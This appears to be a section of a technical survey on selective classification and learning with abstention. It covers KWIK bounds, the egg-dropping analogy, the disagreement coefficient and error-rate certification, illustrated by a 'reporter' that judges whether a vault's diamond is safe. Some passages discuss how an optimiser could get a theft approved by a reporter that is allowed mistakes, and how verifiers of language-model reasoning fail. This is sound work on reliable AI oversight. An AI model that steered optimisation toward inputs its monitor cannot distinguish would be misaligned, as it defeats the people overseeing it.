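When no mistakes are allowed (*k* = 0), this is KWIK learning, and enumeration needs at most |H| − 1 abstentions. The halving algorithm, at the other extreme, never abstains and gives the answer shared by most hypotheses in the version space. Each mistake therefore eliminates at least half of the version space. The true hypothesis is never eliminated, so the algorithm makes at most log₂|H| mistakes. A learner that is allowed that many mistakes never has to abstain, which makes it an ordinary mistake-bound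 learner.

*Online Selective Classification with Limited Feedback* notes that the model differs from KWIK by showing the learner the true label after every round, whether or not the learner abstained. The extra labels are useless when *k* = 0, because the learner then answers only when all surviving hypotheses agree. A learner with *k* = 1 needs them because it could otherwise keep repeating a mistake without finding out. For the vault, someone must therefore eventually discover any theft the reporter approved.

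### One permitted mistake

Suppose the class H has a million hypotheses and the learner may make one mistake. The simplest algorithm of Sayedi and colleagues uses a threshold of √|H|, which is 1,000 here.

1. For each question, the learner counts how many surviving hypotheses answer "yes" and how many answer "no".
2. If the minority has fewer than 1,000 members, the learner gives the majority's answer.
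3. If the minority has 1,000 members or more, the learner outputs ⊥. Whatever the label turns out to be, it eliminates at least 1,000 hypotheses, so this can happen at most 1,000 times.
4. If an answer is wrong, only the minority survives. The learner then has fewer than 1,000 hypotheses left and no mistakes to spare, so it switches to enumeration and abstains at most 998 more times.

The total is below 2,000, or 2√|H| in general. The learner risks its mistake only when a wrong answer would eliminate all but a few hypotheses.

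The owner of the bar could use the same rule. With 90 hypotheses, the threshold is about 9.5. On the first evening, 25 hypotheses predict a fight and 65 do not, so the owner abstains. On the second evening, only 8 of the remaining 25 predict a fight, and the owner correctly answers "no fight". On the fourth evening, 3 of 17 predict a fight. The owner again answers "no fight", but a fight breaks out. Three hypotheses remain, and the owner, using enumeration, abstains on the last two evenings. The owner has abstained three times instead of five, but has failed to predict one fight. The algorithm treats that error as no worse than wrongly predicting a fight.

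### The egg-dropping puzzle

Sayedi and colleagues improve the bound using a well-known puzzle. A player has some identical eggs and wants to find the highest floor of a building from which an egg can fall without breaking. The player can reuse any egg that survives. The puzzle is to work out how many drops the player needs in the worst case.

With one egg, the player has to start at the bottom and try every floor. With two eggs and 100 floors, the player can drop the first egg from floors 10, 20, 30 and so on, then use the second to search the gap below the floor where the first one broke. Gasarch points out in the lecture slides *Egg Problems* that this takes up to 19 drops, while shrinking the gaps reduces the maximum to 14. The player can start at floor 14. If the egg breaks, 13 floors remain to be tried one by one, for a total of up to 14 drops. If it survives, the next drop is from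 floor 27, which leaves 12 floors to try after a break and the same maximum of 14.

A broken egg corresponds to a mistake, which leaves a small set of possibilities, and a surviving egg corresponds to an abstention, which removes a block of those possibilities. The last egg is used for enumeration, so *k* mistakes correspond to *k* + 1 eggs.

The learner can shrink its threshold in the same way. With a million hypotheses, it starts by answering whenever the minority has at most 1,413 members, and lowers this threshold by one after each abstention. If its mistake comes after *j* abstentions, at most 1,413 − *j* hypotheses survive, and the learner abstains at most 1,412 − *j* more times using enumeration. It makes one mistake and abstains at most 1,412 times in total, no matter when the mistake comes. Sayedi and colleagues give the approximate bound √(2|H|), which is about 1,414 here.

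Zhang and Chaudhuri prove a general version. For a finite class, the best learner's mistakes and abstentions together number at most the largest *t* for which

C(*t*, 0) + C(*t*, 1) + … + C(*t*, *k* + 1) ≤ |H|,

where C(*t*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* things from *t*. For a million hypotheses, this gives the last column below. The middle column is the simpler formula of Sayedi and colleagues, (*k* + 1)|H|^(1/(*k*+1)), rounded down.

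| Permitted mistakes | Bound on abstentions (Sayedi and colleagues) | Bound on mistakes plus abstentions (Zhang and Chaudhuri) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000,000 | 999,999 |
| 1 | 2,000 | 1,413 |
| 2 | 300 | 181 |
| 3 | 126 | 70 |
| 9 | 39 | 20 |
| 19 | 39 | 19 |

With *k* = 0 the condition is 1 + *t* ≤ 1,000,000, which gives the 999,999 abstentions of enumeration. With *k* = 1 the sum is 998,992 at *t* = 1,413 and 1,000,406 at *t* = 1,414, so the largest *t* that meets the condition is 1,413. With *k* = 19 the largest is 19, since the sum is 2¹⁹ = 524,288 at *t* = 19 and 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 at *t* = 20. The halving algorithm never abstains and also makes at most 19 mistakes, since log₂ of a million is 19.9 and the number of mistakes is a whole number.

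The sum also appears in the solution of the puzzle. *An O(log N) Time Algorithm for the Generalized Egg Dropping Problem* (Papadopoulos, 2026) gives the number of floors that T drops and K eggs can cover as C(T, 1) + … + C(T, K). Adding 1, for the case where eggs break from every floor, gives the learner's sum with K = *k* + 1. With two eggs and 999,999 floors, the player needs 1,414 drops, one more than the learner's bound of 1,413. The player needs the smallest T for which the sum is at least a million, while the learner's bound is the largest T for which the sum is at most a million.

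The bound is exact for cutoff rules. With a million possible cutoffs, an adversary can force a total of 1,413 mistakes and abstentions on a learner that is allowed one mistake. Other classes, such as the rules that label exactly one string "yes", are easier.

### The extended Littlestone dimension

To find exactly how many abstentions a particular class requires, Zhang and Chaudhuri describe the adversary's strategy as a tree. Each node is a question with a "yes" branch and a "no" branch, and each leaf is a hypothesis that agrees with all the labels on the path to it. If the learner answers, the adversary reveals the opposite label and follows that branch, so the answer is a mistake. If the learner abstains, the adversary follows whichever branch it marked in advance for abstentions. A tree is (*k*, *m*)-difficult if every path with at most *k* mistakes contains at least *m* questions. The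 *extended Littlestone dimension*, ELdim(H, *k*), is the largest *m* for which H has a (*k*, *m*)-difficult tree, or infinity if there is no largest *m*.

This number is the best total of mistakes and abstentions that any deterministic learner can guarantee while making at most *k* mistakes. Zhang and Chaudhuri give an algorithm that achieves it. For a finite class, it extends the formula for A(V), the exact worst case with no mistakes. ELdim(V, *k*) is 0 if V has one member, and for *k* ≥ 1 it is otherwise

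ELdim(V, *k*) = 1 + max min{ELdim(V[x, y], *k*), ELdim(V[x, ȳ], *k* − 1)},

where ȳ is the opposite of y, and the maximum runs over the questions x in the disagreement region and both labels y. The adversary plans to reveal y after an abstention. The learner can accept this, or answer y and force the adversary to reveal ȳ instead, at the price of a mistake.

In the toy vault, a scene with D no, C yes and the door open splits the four rules two against two. A learner allowed one mistake can abstain there and guess at the next disagreement, or guess immediately and abstain later if the guess was wrong. Either way, its mistakes and abstentions total at most two, compared with three abstentions if it may never make a mistake. A learner allowed two mistakes never needs to abstain.

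The definition also covers infinite classes, and for some of them, allowing a finite number of mistakes cannot help. For example, if a cutoff can lie anywhere between 0 and 1, ELdim is infinite for every finite *k*. Exceptions to the best rule also raise Zhang and Chaudhuri's bound. With a million hypotheses and two permitted mistakes, one exception raises it from 181 to about 8,150, because the exception can use up one of the mistakes.

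### Faster algorithms for two classes

Counting the votes of a million hypotheses is easy, but a class defined by 1,000 sensors has 2¹⁰⁰⁰, too many to count one by one. For two classes, Sayedi and colleagues found polynomial-time algorithms that don't need to list the hypotheses.

One is the class of monotone disjunctions, which output "yes" if at least one variable in an unknown subset is on. The vault with 20 sensors is an example if the question is whether the diamond is in danger, because the answer is "yes" when at least one relevant sensor reads "abnormal". The learner starts with all sensors undecided and gradually sorts them into relevant and irrelevant. If a sensor known to be relevant reads "abnormal", the learner answers "danger". If all abnormal readings come from sensors known to be irrelevant, it answers "safe". Otherwise, its answer depends on how many undecided sensors read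 "abnormal". If exactly one does, the learner outputs ⊥, and the label then shows whether that sensor is relevant. If two or more do, it answers "danger". When this answer is wrong, all of those sensors must be irrelevant, so the learner rules out at least two sensors with each mistake.

With *n* sensors and *M* mistakes, the learner abstains at most *n* − 2*M* times, and *M* is at most *n*/2. For 20 sensors, this means at most 10 mistakes, and at most 20 mistakes and abstentions combined. A second version also tracks pairs in which at least one sensor is relevant. It makes at most *n*/3 mistakes and abstains at most 3*n*/2 − 3*M* times.

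Reducing mistakes much further requires many more abstentions. Demaine and Zadimoghaddam (2013), in *Learning Disjunctions*, give a polynomial-time algorithm that makes at most ε*n* mistakes for any fixed ε > 0. Its abstentions grow only in proportion to *n*, but the constant is doubly exponential in 1/ε. Another of their algorithms makes on the order of *n* log log *n*/log *n* mistakes and abstains on the order of *n*² log log *n* times. They also prove that if the number of mistakes grows more slowly than *n*/log *n*, the number of abstentions must grow faster than any polynomial. This bound applies to a learner allowed a single mistake, however much computing time it has.

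The other class, linear separators, is closer to a linear probe. A linear separator computes a weighted sum of *d* inputs and answers "yes" if the sum is positive. There are infinitely many possible weights, so the learner estimates volumes instead of counting. It samples weight vectors at random from those that fit the labels so far. If nearly all of them agree, it gives their answer, and a mistake eliminates nearly all of the remaining volume. Otherwise it abstains. The method needs a margin γ, meaning that every input, scaled to length 1, lies at least γ from the boundary between "yes" and "no". Small changes to the true weights then leave every answer correct, so the remaining volume can never fall below a fixed minimum. With high probability, the learner makes at most *k* mistakes and abstains on the order of R^(1/*k*) log R times, where R = (1 + √*d*/γ)ᵈ.

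For a probe that reads 4,000 activations with a margin of 0.1, log R is about 25,800. Even with 4,000 mistakes allowed, the bound is about 16 million abstentions, ignoring constant factors. The noise-free bound for a probe that reports an exact number was only 4,000 abstentions. That bound is lower because an exact number gives an equation for the weights, while a "yes" or "no" shows only which side of the boundary an input is on.

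### Which mistakes to permit

The disjunction algorithms guess only when they answer "danger", so all their mistakes are false alarms and they never approve a theft. A builder who cares mainly about thefts can set a limit on false approvals alone.

*Verify to Amplify* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2026) studies this version for verifiers that check each step of a language model's reasoning. The verifier may accept at most *k* incorrect steps, and the goal is to minimise its total mistakes, including rejections of correct steps. The paper treats the two kinds of mistake differently because a system can build on an error that its verifier accepted, whereas after a wrong rejection it can ask the generator for another attempt. For a finite class, the paper's bound on total mistakes is the same binomial sum. For some classes, including the rules for the 20 sensors, avoiding every false acceptance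 is much easier than avoiding every error.

Other classes still require many abstentions if the reporter can make no mistakes. Suppose that exactly one of a million plans is a theft, and nobody knows which. A reporter that must never approve a theft may have to block 999,999 good plans before it finds the bad one. If it may approve one theft, it can approve every plan until the theft happens, and block no good plans. Balcan and colleagues use a class of this form to show that permitting one more false acceptance can prevent any number of false rejections.

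Whether one false "yes" is acceptable depends partly on how much harm it does. Suppose it does as much harm as 10,000 abstentions, and assume the worst case in the million-hypothesis table. The total harm is then equivalent to 999,999 abstentions with no permitted mistakes, 10,000 + 1,412 = 11,412 with one, and 20,000 + 179 = 20,179 with two. Permitting one mistake is best here, and it is better than permitting none unless a false "yes" does more harm than 998,587 abstentions. A reporter that will face fewer than 10,000 questions should still make no mistakes, because abstaining on all of them would do less harm than one false "yes".

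A false "yes" does far less harm during training, when people check each answer before anything acts on it. Balcan and colleagues train their verifier by having it check a generator's attempts while an expert corrects its mistakes. The finished system outputs either a solution or "I don't know". On new problems from the same distribution, with the same generators, their bound on the rate of wrong solutions depends on how many false acceptances the verifier is allowed, and the rate is zero if it is allowed none.

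Rehearsal may leave the permitted mistake unused, though. If people check 1,000 of the million plans, chosen at random, the chance that the theft is among them is one in 1,000, so the reporter will probably still approve the theft after training. On plans chosen at random it would be wrong once in a million times, but a search for convincing footage could propose the theft first. The reporter would make only its one permitted mistake and answer every later question correctly, but the diamond would be gone. The reporter avoids 999,999 abstentions by approving plans it cannot tell apart from the theft, so if an optimiser can find the theft, abstaining on all of them would have been better.

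Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, point out that most guarantees in online learning assume every mistake is recoverable. They instead score a learner by the product of its chances of avoiding catastrophe in each round, so a chance of zero in any round makes the whole score zero. They prove that, in general, a learner must either keep asking a mentor for help or be almost certain to cause a catastrophe. They also give an algorithm that asks for help less and less often and does almost as well as the mentor, provided the mentor's policy comes from a class that a learner could learn if mistakes were harmless.

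## Zero errors from a fixed set of training examples

A KWIK reporter needs someone to inspect the vault each time it abstains, but a builder may be able to pay for inspections only before the reporter goes into use. The *consistent selective strategy* of El-Yaniv and Wiener suits this case. The learner trains on *m* labelled examples, drawn independently from the same distribution as the later questions, and never sees another label, even after it outputs ⊥.

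### Why it never errs

The learner answers a question only if all the rules in the version space V agree. This is enumeration, except that the learner stops learning after the last example. As with enumeration, correct labels keep the true rule in V, so a unanimous answer is correct. This argument uses no probabilities, so the fixed distribution matters only for coverage. An unlucky sample leaves more rules in V and makes the learner abstain more often, but it cannot cause an error.

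No other learner that is certain to avoid errors can cover more. As with enumeration, if such a learner answers a question *x* on which V is divided, some rule in V gives the opposite answer and could be the true one. To complete the proof for random samples, El-Yaniv and Wiener construct a distribution that gives *x* a small probability and spreads the rest over the sampled inputs, so that this sample and this question can both occur. Balsubramani notes that the result does not rule out a learner that abstains less but whose answers are all correct only with high probability.

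A large majority in V does not guarantee a correct answer either. *Agnostic Pointwise-Competitive Selective Classification* (Wiener and El-Yaniv, 2015) gives an example in which the best rule differs from all the others on a single input. Unless that input is common, the sample will probably not include it, and then even an overwhelming majority will be wrong on it.

### Coverage for a finite class

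With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the examples, the learner's coverage is at least

1 − (1/*m*) [(ln 2) · min(|H|, |X|) + ln(1/δ)],

where |X| is the number of possible inputs. The proof bounds the chance that too many rules survive. Choose a share ε of abstentions that would be too high, and call a set of rules bad if its members all agree on at most 1 − ε of the questions. A bad set can survive intact only if all *m* examples fall where its members agree, and the chance of this is at most (1 − ε)^*m*, which is at most e^(−ε*m*). The class has 2^|H| subsets, so the chance that any bad set survives is at most 2^|H| · e^(−ε*m*). Setting this equal to δ and solving for ε gives the bound. If there are fewer inputs than rules, the proof counts the possible regions of agreement instead, of which there are at most 2^|X|.

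For the 90 hypotheses about the bar and 95% confidence, the bracketed term is 62.4 + 3.0 = 65.4. The table compares the result with a standard bound for an ordinary learner, which picks any rule in V and answers every question. That learner's error rate is at most (ln|H| + ln(1/δ))/*m*.

| Labelled evenings | Consistent selective strategy | Ordinary learner |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | Answers at least 34.6%, none wrongly | Answers all, at most 7.5% wrongly |
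| 10,000 | Answers at least 99.3%, none wrongly | Answers all, at most 0.075% wrongly |

The bound on abstentions grows with the number of rules, whereas an ordinary learner's bound on errors grows only with the logarithm of that number. With a million rules, guaranteeing 99% coverage takes about 69 million examples, but guaranteeing that an ordinary learner makes at most 1% errors takes only about 1,700.

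Under many distributions, the owner needs far fewer evenings than the bound suggests. If each of the ten patrons comes to the bar independently on half of all evenings, every false hypothesis disagrees with the true one on at least a quarter of evenings. After 21 evenings, the chance that any of the 89 false hypotheses still fits the data is below 5%. If none does, the owner can answer every question, although the bound gives no guarantee until 66 evenings have passed.

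A guarantee that holds for every distribution cannot be much better, though. El-Yaniv and Wiener use rules that each output "yes" on exactly one input, and make those inputs rare. Each "no" then eliminates only one rule, as in the KWIK setting. With 90 such rules and 100 examples, coverage is at most 88.8% with probability at least 5%. In general, the unavoidable loss of coverage is about |H|/(8*m*), which has the same form as the bound but a smaller constant.

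### Linear classifiers and the two arcs

The bound is useless when the class is infinite, and for linear classifiers no better proof can give a useful bound in general. El-Yaniv and Wiener place all the inputs on two arcs in a plane, which bulge towards each other like the brackets in ")(". The true rule is a straight line through the gap, which labels every point on the right arc "yes" and every point on the left arc "no".

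For any finite sample, a new point on the right arc sticks out beyond the sampled points around it, because the arc is curved. One line can pass to the left of the new point and label it "yes", while another can separate it from the sampled "yes" points, without touching the left arc, and label it "no". Both lines fit the sample, so the learner must abstain. The same is true for every point outside the sample. Since a finite sample has probability zero on a continuous arc, coverage is exactly zero for every *m*.

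An ordinary learner does well here. Lines in a plane have a VC dimension of 3, so the error rate of any line that fits the sample falls roughly in proportion to 1/*m*. Each line that fits is wrong about at most a small part of an arc, but the parts that different lines get wrong together cover both arcs.

### When an infinite class is harmless

Cutoffs on a line are also an infinite class, and a KWIK adversary can make their learner abstain forever. The same class is easy when questions are random. After *m* examples, the learner abstains only on questions that fall between the highest "yes" and the lowest "no". Such a question becomes either the new highest "yes" or the new lowest "no" among the *m* + 1 inputs. Each of these inputs is equally likely to have come last, so the chance of abstaining is at most 2/(*m* + 1), which is under 2% after 100 examples.

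The argument extends to other classes with the 2 replaced by the *star number*, which Hanneke and Yang define in *Minimax Analysis of Active Learning* (2014). The star number is the size *s* of the largest set of inputs for which there is a central rule and, for each input, another rule that differs from the central one on that input but on none of the other *s* − 1. Among *m* + 1 labelled inputs, those that would cause an abstention if they came last form such a set, with the true rule as the central one. There are at most *s* of them, so the average rate of abstention is at most *s*/(*m* + 1). Hanneke proves in *Refined Error Bounds for Several Learning Algorithms* (2015) that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the rate is of order (*s* + ln(1/δ))/*m*.

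The star number also limits the coverage that any learner can guarantee. If questions are drawn uniformly from the *s* inputs of a star and the central rule is true, the learner has to abstain on every input it has not seen, so its coverage is at most *m*/*s*. For lines in a plane, *s* is infinite because any number of points on an arc form a star.

It can be very large for a finite class too. The vault with 20 sensors has 184,756 patterns in which exactly ten read "normal". If all 20 sensors matter, every one is unsafe. For each pattern, the hypothesis that only its ten normal sensors matter predicts "safe" for that pattern and "unsafe" for all the others. If these patterns are equally common, 10,000 examples give a coverage of at most 5.4%.

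### The disagreement coefficient

For classes with an infinite star number, a useful guarantee has to depend on the distribution. The usual measure is Hanneke's *disagreement coefficient*. Let B(h\*, *r*) be the set of rules that differ from the true rule h\* on at most a share *r* of questions, and let ΔB(h\*, *r*) be the probability of a question on which some of these rules disagree. The coefficient is

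θ(*r*₀) = sup ΔB(h\*, *r*)/*r*, taken over all *r* > *r*₀.

Each rule in B(h\*, *r*) makes few errors, and θ measures how widely the errors of all these rules are spread. For cutoffs, the rules within *r* of the truth differ from it only in a strip of probability *r* on each side of the true cutoff, so ΔB is at most 2*r* and θ is at most 2. For the two arcs, a line can cut off any chosen point while making as few errors as desired, so ΔB is 1 for every *r* and θ(*r*₀) grows as 1/*r*₀, which is the fastest growth possible.

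With probability at least 1 − δ, every rule that fits all *m* examples differs from the true rule on at most a share *r* of questions, where *r* is of order (*d* ln(*m*/*d*) + ln(1/δ))/*m* and *d* is the VC dimension. By the definition of the coefficient θ, the questions on which these rules disagree with one another have total probability at most θ(*r*)·*r*. The learner abstains only on those questions, so its coverage is at least 1 − θ(*r*)·*r*.

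*A Compression Technique for Analyzing Disagreement-Based Active Learning* (Wiener, Hanneke and El-Yaniv, 2014) collects known values of θ. If the inputs are uniform on a sphere in *k* dimensions and the boundary between "yes" and "no" passes through the centre, θ is within a factor of 4 of π√*k* for small *r*₀. For a linear probe that reads 4,000 activations, π√*k* is about 200. Such a probe needs on the order of 4,000 × 200/0.01 = 80 million examples to bring abstentions down to 1%, ignoring constants and logarithms. If the boundary need not pass through the centre, the sphere is one of the worst distributions, according to Wiener and El-Yaniv, because its points stick out as the points on the arcs do.

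More generally, θ(*r*₀) grows more slowly than 1/*r*₀ for linear classifiers whenever the inputs have a probability density. Coverage then tends to 100% as *m* grows. This result does not apply to the two arcs, because a curve has no density in the plane. How quickly coverage approaches 100% depends on the distribution and the true rule, so a builder who knows only that a density exists cannot tell how many examples are enough.

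El-Yaniv and Wiener prove an explicit rate for linear classifiers with *d* inputs when the distribution is a mixture of a fixed number of Gaussians. For a fixed δ, the share of abstentions is at most of order (log *m*)^(*d*²)/*m*. With two inputs this order is (log *m*)⁴/*m*, but with ten it is (log *m*)¹⁰⁰/*m*, which stays above 1 until *m* reaches about 10²⁸¹.

The proof depends on the *version space compression set*, the smallest subset of the examples that leaves the same version space. In the toy vault, this is scene 3 alone, since its label eliminates both rule 3 and rule 4. For linear classifiers, only examples at the corners of the "yes" and "no" clouds can belong to this set, and *m* examples drawn from a Gaussian mixture have on the order of (log *m*)^(*d*−1) corners on average. The reporter abstains on a new question only if that question would belong to the compression set once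 added to the sample. The argument used for cutoffs then gives an average abstention rate of order (log *m*)^(*d*−1)/*m*. For ten inputs, this drops below 1 at around 10¹³ examples, which is far fewer than 10²⁸¹ but still more than most builders could collect.

An *active learner* chooses which examples to have labelled, and the same region of disagreement determines how many labels it needs. It needs to ask for a label only when the surviving rules disagree. With cutoffs and random questions, it asks for at most about 28 labels on average in the first million questions. *The Relationship Between Agnostic Selective Classification Active Learning and the Disagreement Coefficient* (Gelbhart and El-Yaniv, 2017) proves that fast growth in coverage, an exponential saving in labels and a slowly growing θ are equivalent.

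### Two refits for each question

Nobody can list infinitely many rules, but the learner doesn't need a list. For a new question *x*, it adds *x* to the training data with the label "yes" and checks whether any rule in the class fits everything. It then repeats the check with the label "no". If both fits exist, the surviving rules disagree about *x* and the learner outputs ⊥. If only one exists, its label is the answer. (The paper's lemma has the learner answer only if neither fit exists, but the true rule always supplies one of them. The proof uses the condition given here.)

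For linear classifiers, each check determines whether a plane can separate the "yes" points from the "no" points. El-Yaniv and Wiener cite a test that takes at most on the order of *m r*³ steps, where *m* is the number of examples, *d* is the number of activations, and *r* is at most the smaller of *m* and *d* + 1. With 4,000 activations and 100,000 examples, this bound is about 6 × 10¹⁵ steps per check, and each question requires two checks.

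The two checks also show how often a reporter must abstain when its class is flexible. A linear rule with 4,000 inputs and an adjustable offset can fit any labels on 4,001 points in general position. After 4,000 examples, the rule can therefore still fit either label for every new question, so the probe always abstains. A neural network large enough to fit either label at any new input would never answer.

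The strategy can still improve other methods. A builder who already has a rule for abstaining, such as a confidence threshold, can override it and answer whenever only one fit exists. The extra answers are certain to be correct if the true rule is in the class. El-Yaniv and Wiener used this to improve the common method of abstaining on points close to a linear classifier's boundary.

### Noisy labels and missing rules

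If some labels are wrong or the true rule is not in the class, V may not contain the true rule and may even be empty. *Agnostic Selective Classification* (El-Yaniv and Wiener, 2011) replaces the true rule with h\*, the rule in the class with the lowest error rate. A selective classifier is *pointwise-competitive* if it agrees with h\* on every question it answers.

Their learner keeps every rule whose error rate on the training data is close to the lowest achieved by any rule. "Close" means within

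4 √(2(*d* ln(2e*m*/*d*) + ln(8/δ))/*m*).

This margin, written 2σ, is wide enough that the learner keeps h\* with high probability. With high probability, the training error of h\* is at most σ above its true error, and the true error of the best-fitting rule is at most σ above its training error. Since h\* has the lowest true error, its training error is at most 2σ above the lowest training error of any rule. The learner answers only when all the rules it has kept agree, so if h\* is among them, every answer matches that of h\*.

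The wide margin greatly reduces coverage. When learning a cutoff from 10,000 examples with δ = 0.05, the learner keeps every cutoff whose training error is within 22.6 percentage points of the lowest. Even if every label is correct, it abstains on about 45% of questions, whereas the consistent selective strategy would abstain on about 0.02%. With a million examples, the margin shrinks to 2.6 points and abstentions to about 5%.

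To guarantee coverage, the 2011 and 2015 papers also assume a *Bernstein condition*, under which a rule with nearly the lowest error rate must give nearly the same answers as h\*. Gelbhart and El-Yaniv remove this assumption with a tighter margin, but their bound on abstentions includes a term that is proportional to the error rate of h\* and does not shrink as *m* grows. Two rules that are each wrong on 1% of questions can differ on 2% of them, and more data may never show which is better. Multiplying 2% by a θ of 200 gives 400%, so the bound does not guarantee that the probe on 4,000 activations will answer any questions.

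Refitting works here too. The learner finds the best fit, then the best fit that gives *x* the opposite answer, and abstains on *x* if their training errors differ by no more than the margin. Wiener and El-Yaniv call this difference the *disbelief index*. Finding the linear rule with the fewest training errors is computationally hard in general, so they approximate it with support vector machines. They give *x* ten times the weight of all the training data combined to force its label.

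They tested this approximation on six medical data sets, with 100 training examples from each. Ranking questions by the approximation gave lower error than ranking them by distance from the boundary on five of the sets, and indistinguishable error on the sixth. On the Pima data, the older method's error never fell below 8% at any coverage, while the new method's error fell steadily to zero as it answered fewer questions. But the experiments tested the index only as a ranking. For a linear classifier with eight inputs and 100 examples, the margin in the theorem is about 3.7. Error rates cannot differ by more than 1, so the guaranteed version would have abstained on every question.

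*Agnostic Online Learning with Reliable Abstention* (Montasser, 2026) allows arbitrary labels in the setting where an adversary inserts questions among random ones. The learner uses pairs of rules in which one rule outputs "yes" on every question where the other does, and it answers where the pair agrees. It gives less weight to pairs that have made more mistakes. For linear classifiers and *T* questions, the number of mistakes it makes beyond the best rule's and the number of random questions on which it abstains can both be of order *T*^(2/3), ignoring logarithms and factors that depend on the class. When *T* is a million, *T*^(2/3) is 10,000. The guarantee limits only the totals, so any single answer may differ from the best rule's.

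### What "as good as the best rule" gives up

Random labelling errors do not by themselves make a pointwise-competitive reporter untruthful. If the true rule is in the class and people mislabel 10% of examples at random, a rule that differs from the truth on a share *t* of questions disagrees with the labels at a rate of 0.1 + 0.8*t*. The true rule still has the lowest error rate, so with high probability every answer the reporter gives is true. This is no longer certain, because an unlucky sample can eliminate the true rule, and the reporter abstains somewhat more often.

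Much more is lost if the true rule is missing. Suppose the toy vault lacks rule 1, and rule 2, "answer C", is clearly the best rule left. With enough correctly labelled examples, the learner keeps only rule 2, which is wrong on 6% of questions. The learner still satisfies its guarantee because its answers all match the best available rule, and more data will not change them.

The error rate among answered questions can be higher than the best rule's overall rate. If the best rule, h\*, errs on 6% of all questions, and all of those errors fall in the half that a reporter answers, the selective risk is 12%. The 2011 paper guarantees only that the reporter does as well as h\* on the questions it answers, and h\* may do worse on those questions than on the rest.

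A builder can make the class more likely to contain the true rule by adding rules to it. Wiener and El-Yaniv point out that a pointwise-competitive classifier cannot overfit, however expressive its class, but may abstain on every input.

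## Setting a confidence threshold and certifying the error rate

If a reporter built from a large neural network answered only when every rule that fits the data agreed, it would almost never answer. In practice, a builder trains one network, computes a confidence score for each answer, and has the reporter output ⊥ when the score is below a threshold. The builder can derive the threshold from how bad errors are relative to abstentions, or use a labelled sample to choose a threshold and certify that it meets a target error rate. Certification works even if no setting of the network's weights gives the true rule.

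### Chow's rule

Suppose a reporter gains 1 point for a right answer, gets 0 for ⊥, and loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer, where *t* is between 0 and 1. If its best answer is right with probability *q*, the expected score from answering is

*q* − (1 − *q*) · *t*/(1 − *t*) = (*q* − *t*)/(1 − *t*).

The expected score is positive exactly when *q* is greater than *t*, so the reporter should answer above *t* and abstain below it. With *t* = 0.9, a wrong answer loses 9 points. On average, an answer with a 95% chance of being right scores 0.95 − 0.05 × 9 = 0.5 points, and one with an 80% chance loses 1 point.

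This policy is Chow's rule, which *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) credits to Chow's 1970 paper on the tradeoff between errors and rejections. In the vault, where a false "yes" is 10,000 times as bad as blocking a good plan, *t* is about 0.9999. Only "yes" needs a threshold this high, because a wrong "no" does no more harm than ⊥.

Chow's rule is optimal only if *q* is the true probability. A reporter that states 95% confidence but is right 80% of the time will keep answering at *t* = 0.9 and lose one point per answer on average. *The ACUTE Protocol* (2026) applies a related rule to language models by combining a confidence estimator with the policy that maximizes expected utility. A developer can also use the penalty as a scoring rule in training, but a trained reporter needs only a threshold.

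### The risk–coverage curve

A builder who cannot quantify how much worse a wrong answer is than an abstention can still compare the results of different thresholds. The example table below lists a reporter's answers to ten questions whose true answers are known, from most to least confident. Each row lowers the threshold just enough to include one more answer.

| Answers given | Score of the latest | Is it right? | Coverage | Selective risk |
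|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | Yes | 10% | 0% |
| 2 | 0.97 | Yes | 20% | 0% |
| 3 | 0.95 | Yes | 30% | 0% |
| 4 | 0.91 | No | 40% | 25.0% |
| 5 | 0.88 | Yes | 50% | 20.0% |
| 6 | 0.80 | Yes | 60% | 16.7% |
| 7 | 0.74 | Yes | 70% | 14.3% |
| 8 | 0.66 | No | 80% | 25.0% |
| 9 | 0.60 | Yes | 90% | 22.2% |
| 10 | 0.52 | No | 100% | 30.0% |

Plotting the last column against coverage gives the *risk–coverage curve*. Papers such as *Leveraging Data to Say No* (2026) use the area under this curve to summarise performance across coverage levels, and a lower area is better. Here it is roughly the average of the last column, or 0.153. The risk jumps to 25% at the fourth answer and falls to 14.3% by the seventh. Because it does not rise steadily with coverage, a safe threshold is harder to find.

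### Certifying an error rate

One simple method is to pick the most permissive threshold at which the observed error rate meets the target, as in *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026). With a target of 15%, the reporter would give the first seven answers in the table, one of which is wrong. This is weak evidence that the true error rate meets the target, because a reporter with a true selective risk of 52% would make at most one error in seven answers about 5% of the time.

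Geifman and El-Yaniv use a bound that takes account of sample size. If the true error rate is *b*, the chance of seeing at most *k* errors in *n* randomly drawn answers is

Σ C(*n*, *j*) *b*^*j* (1 − *b*)^(*n*−*j*), summed from *j* = 0 to *k*.

The bound is the value of *b* that makes this chance equal to δ. If the true rate were higher than *b*, the probability of a sample this good would be less than δ.

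With no errors, the sum reduces to (1 − *b*)^*n* = δ, so *b* = 1 − δ^(1/*n*). At 95% confidence, 300 answers without an error therefore certify an error rate of at most 1 − 0.05^(1/300), or 0.99%. One error raises the certified rate to 1.6%, and two raise it to 2.1%. Certifying a rate of one in 10,000 takes almost 30,000 answers without an error.

Geifman and El-Yaniv note that this is the tightest possible numerical bound in this setting, and that textbook formulas such as Hoeffding's inequality only approximate it. For 300 answers without an error, Hoeffding's inequality certifies only that the error rate is at most 7.1%.

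The calculation assumes that the builder chose the threshold before seeing the labels. A builder who tries many thresholds and keeps whichever looks best is more likely to end up with one that did well by chance. Geifman and El-Yaniv's procedure limits the number of thresholds tried and corrects for that number.

1. Set aside *m* labelled questions that played no part in training the network, and sort them by confidence score.
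2. Put the threshold at the score in the middle of the current range.
3. Count the errors among the questions that score at least this much, and compute the binomial bound with δ/*k* in place of δ, where *k* is log₂ *m* rounded up.
4. If the bound is below the target *r*\*, continue with the lower half of the range, where the reporter answers more. Otherwise, continue with the upper half.
5. After *k* rounds, output the last threshold and its bound.

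If each of the *k* bounds fails with probability at most δ/*k*, the chance that any of them fails is at most δ. The correction is small because a binary search tries few thresholds. With 1,000 labelled questions, *k* is 10, and the correction raises the certified bound on the error rate for 300 answers without an error from 0.99% to 1.75%.

However, the published proof has a gap. It applies the binomial bound as if each threshold were fixed in advance, but the labels determine every threshold after the first. A builder can avoid the problem by listing the candidate thresholds before looking at any labels and dividing δ by the number of candidates. With 20 candidates, a builder who sees no errors in 300 answers can certify an error rate of at most 2.0%.

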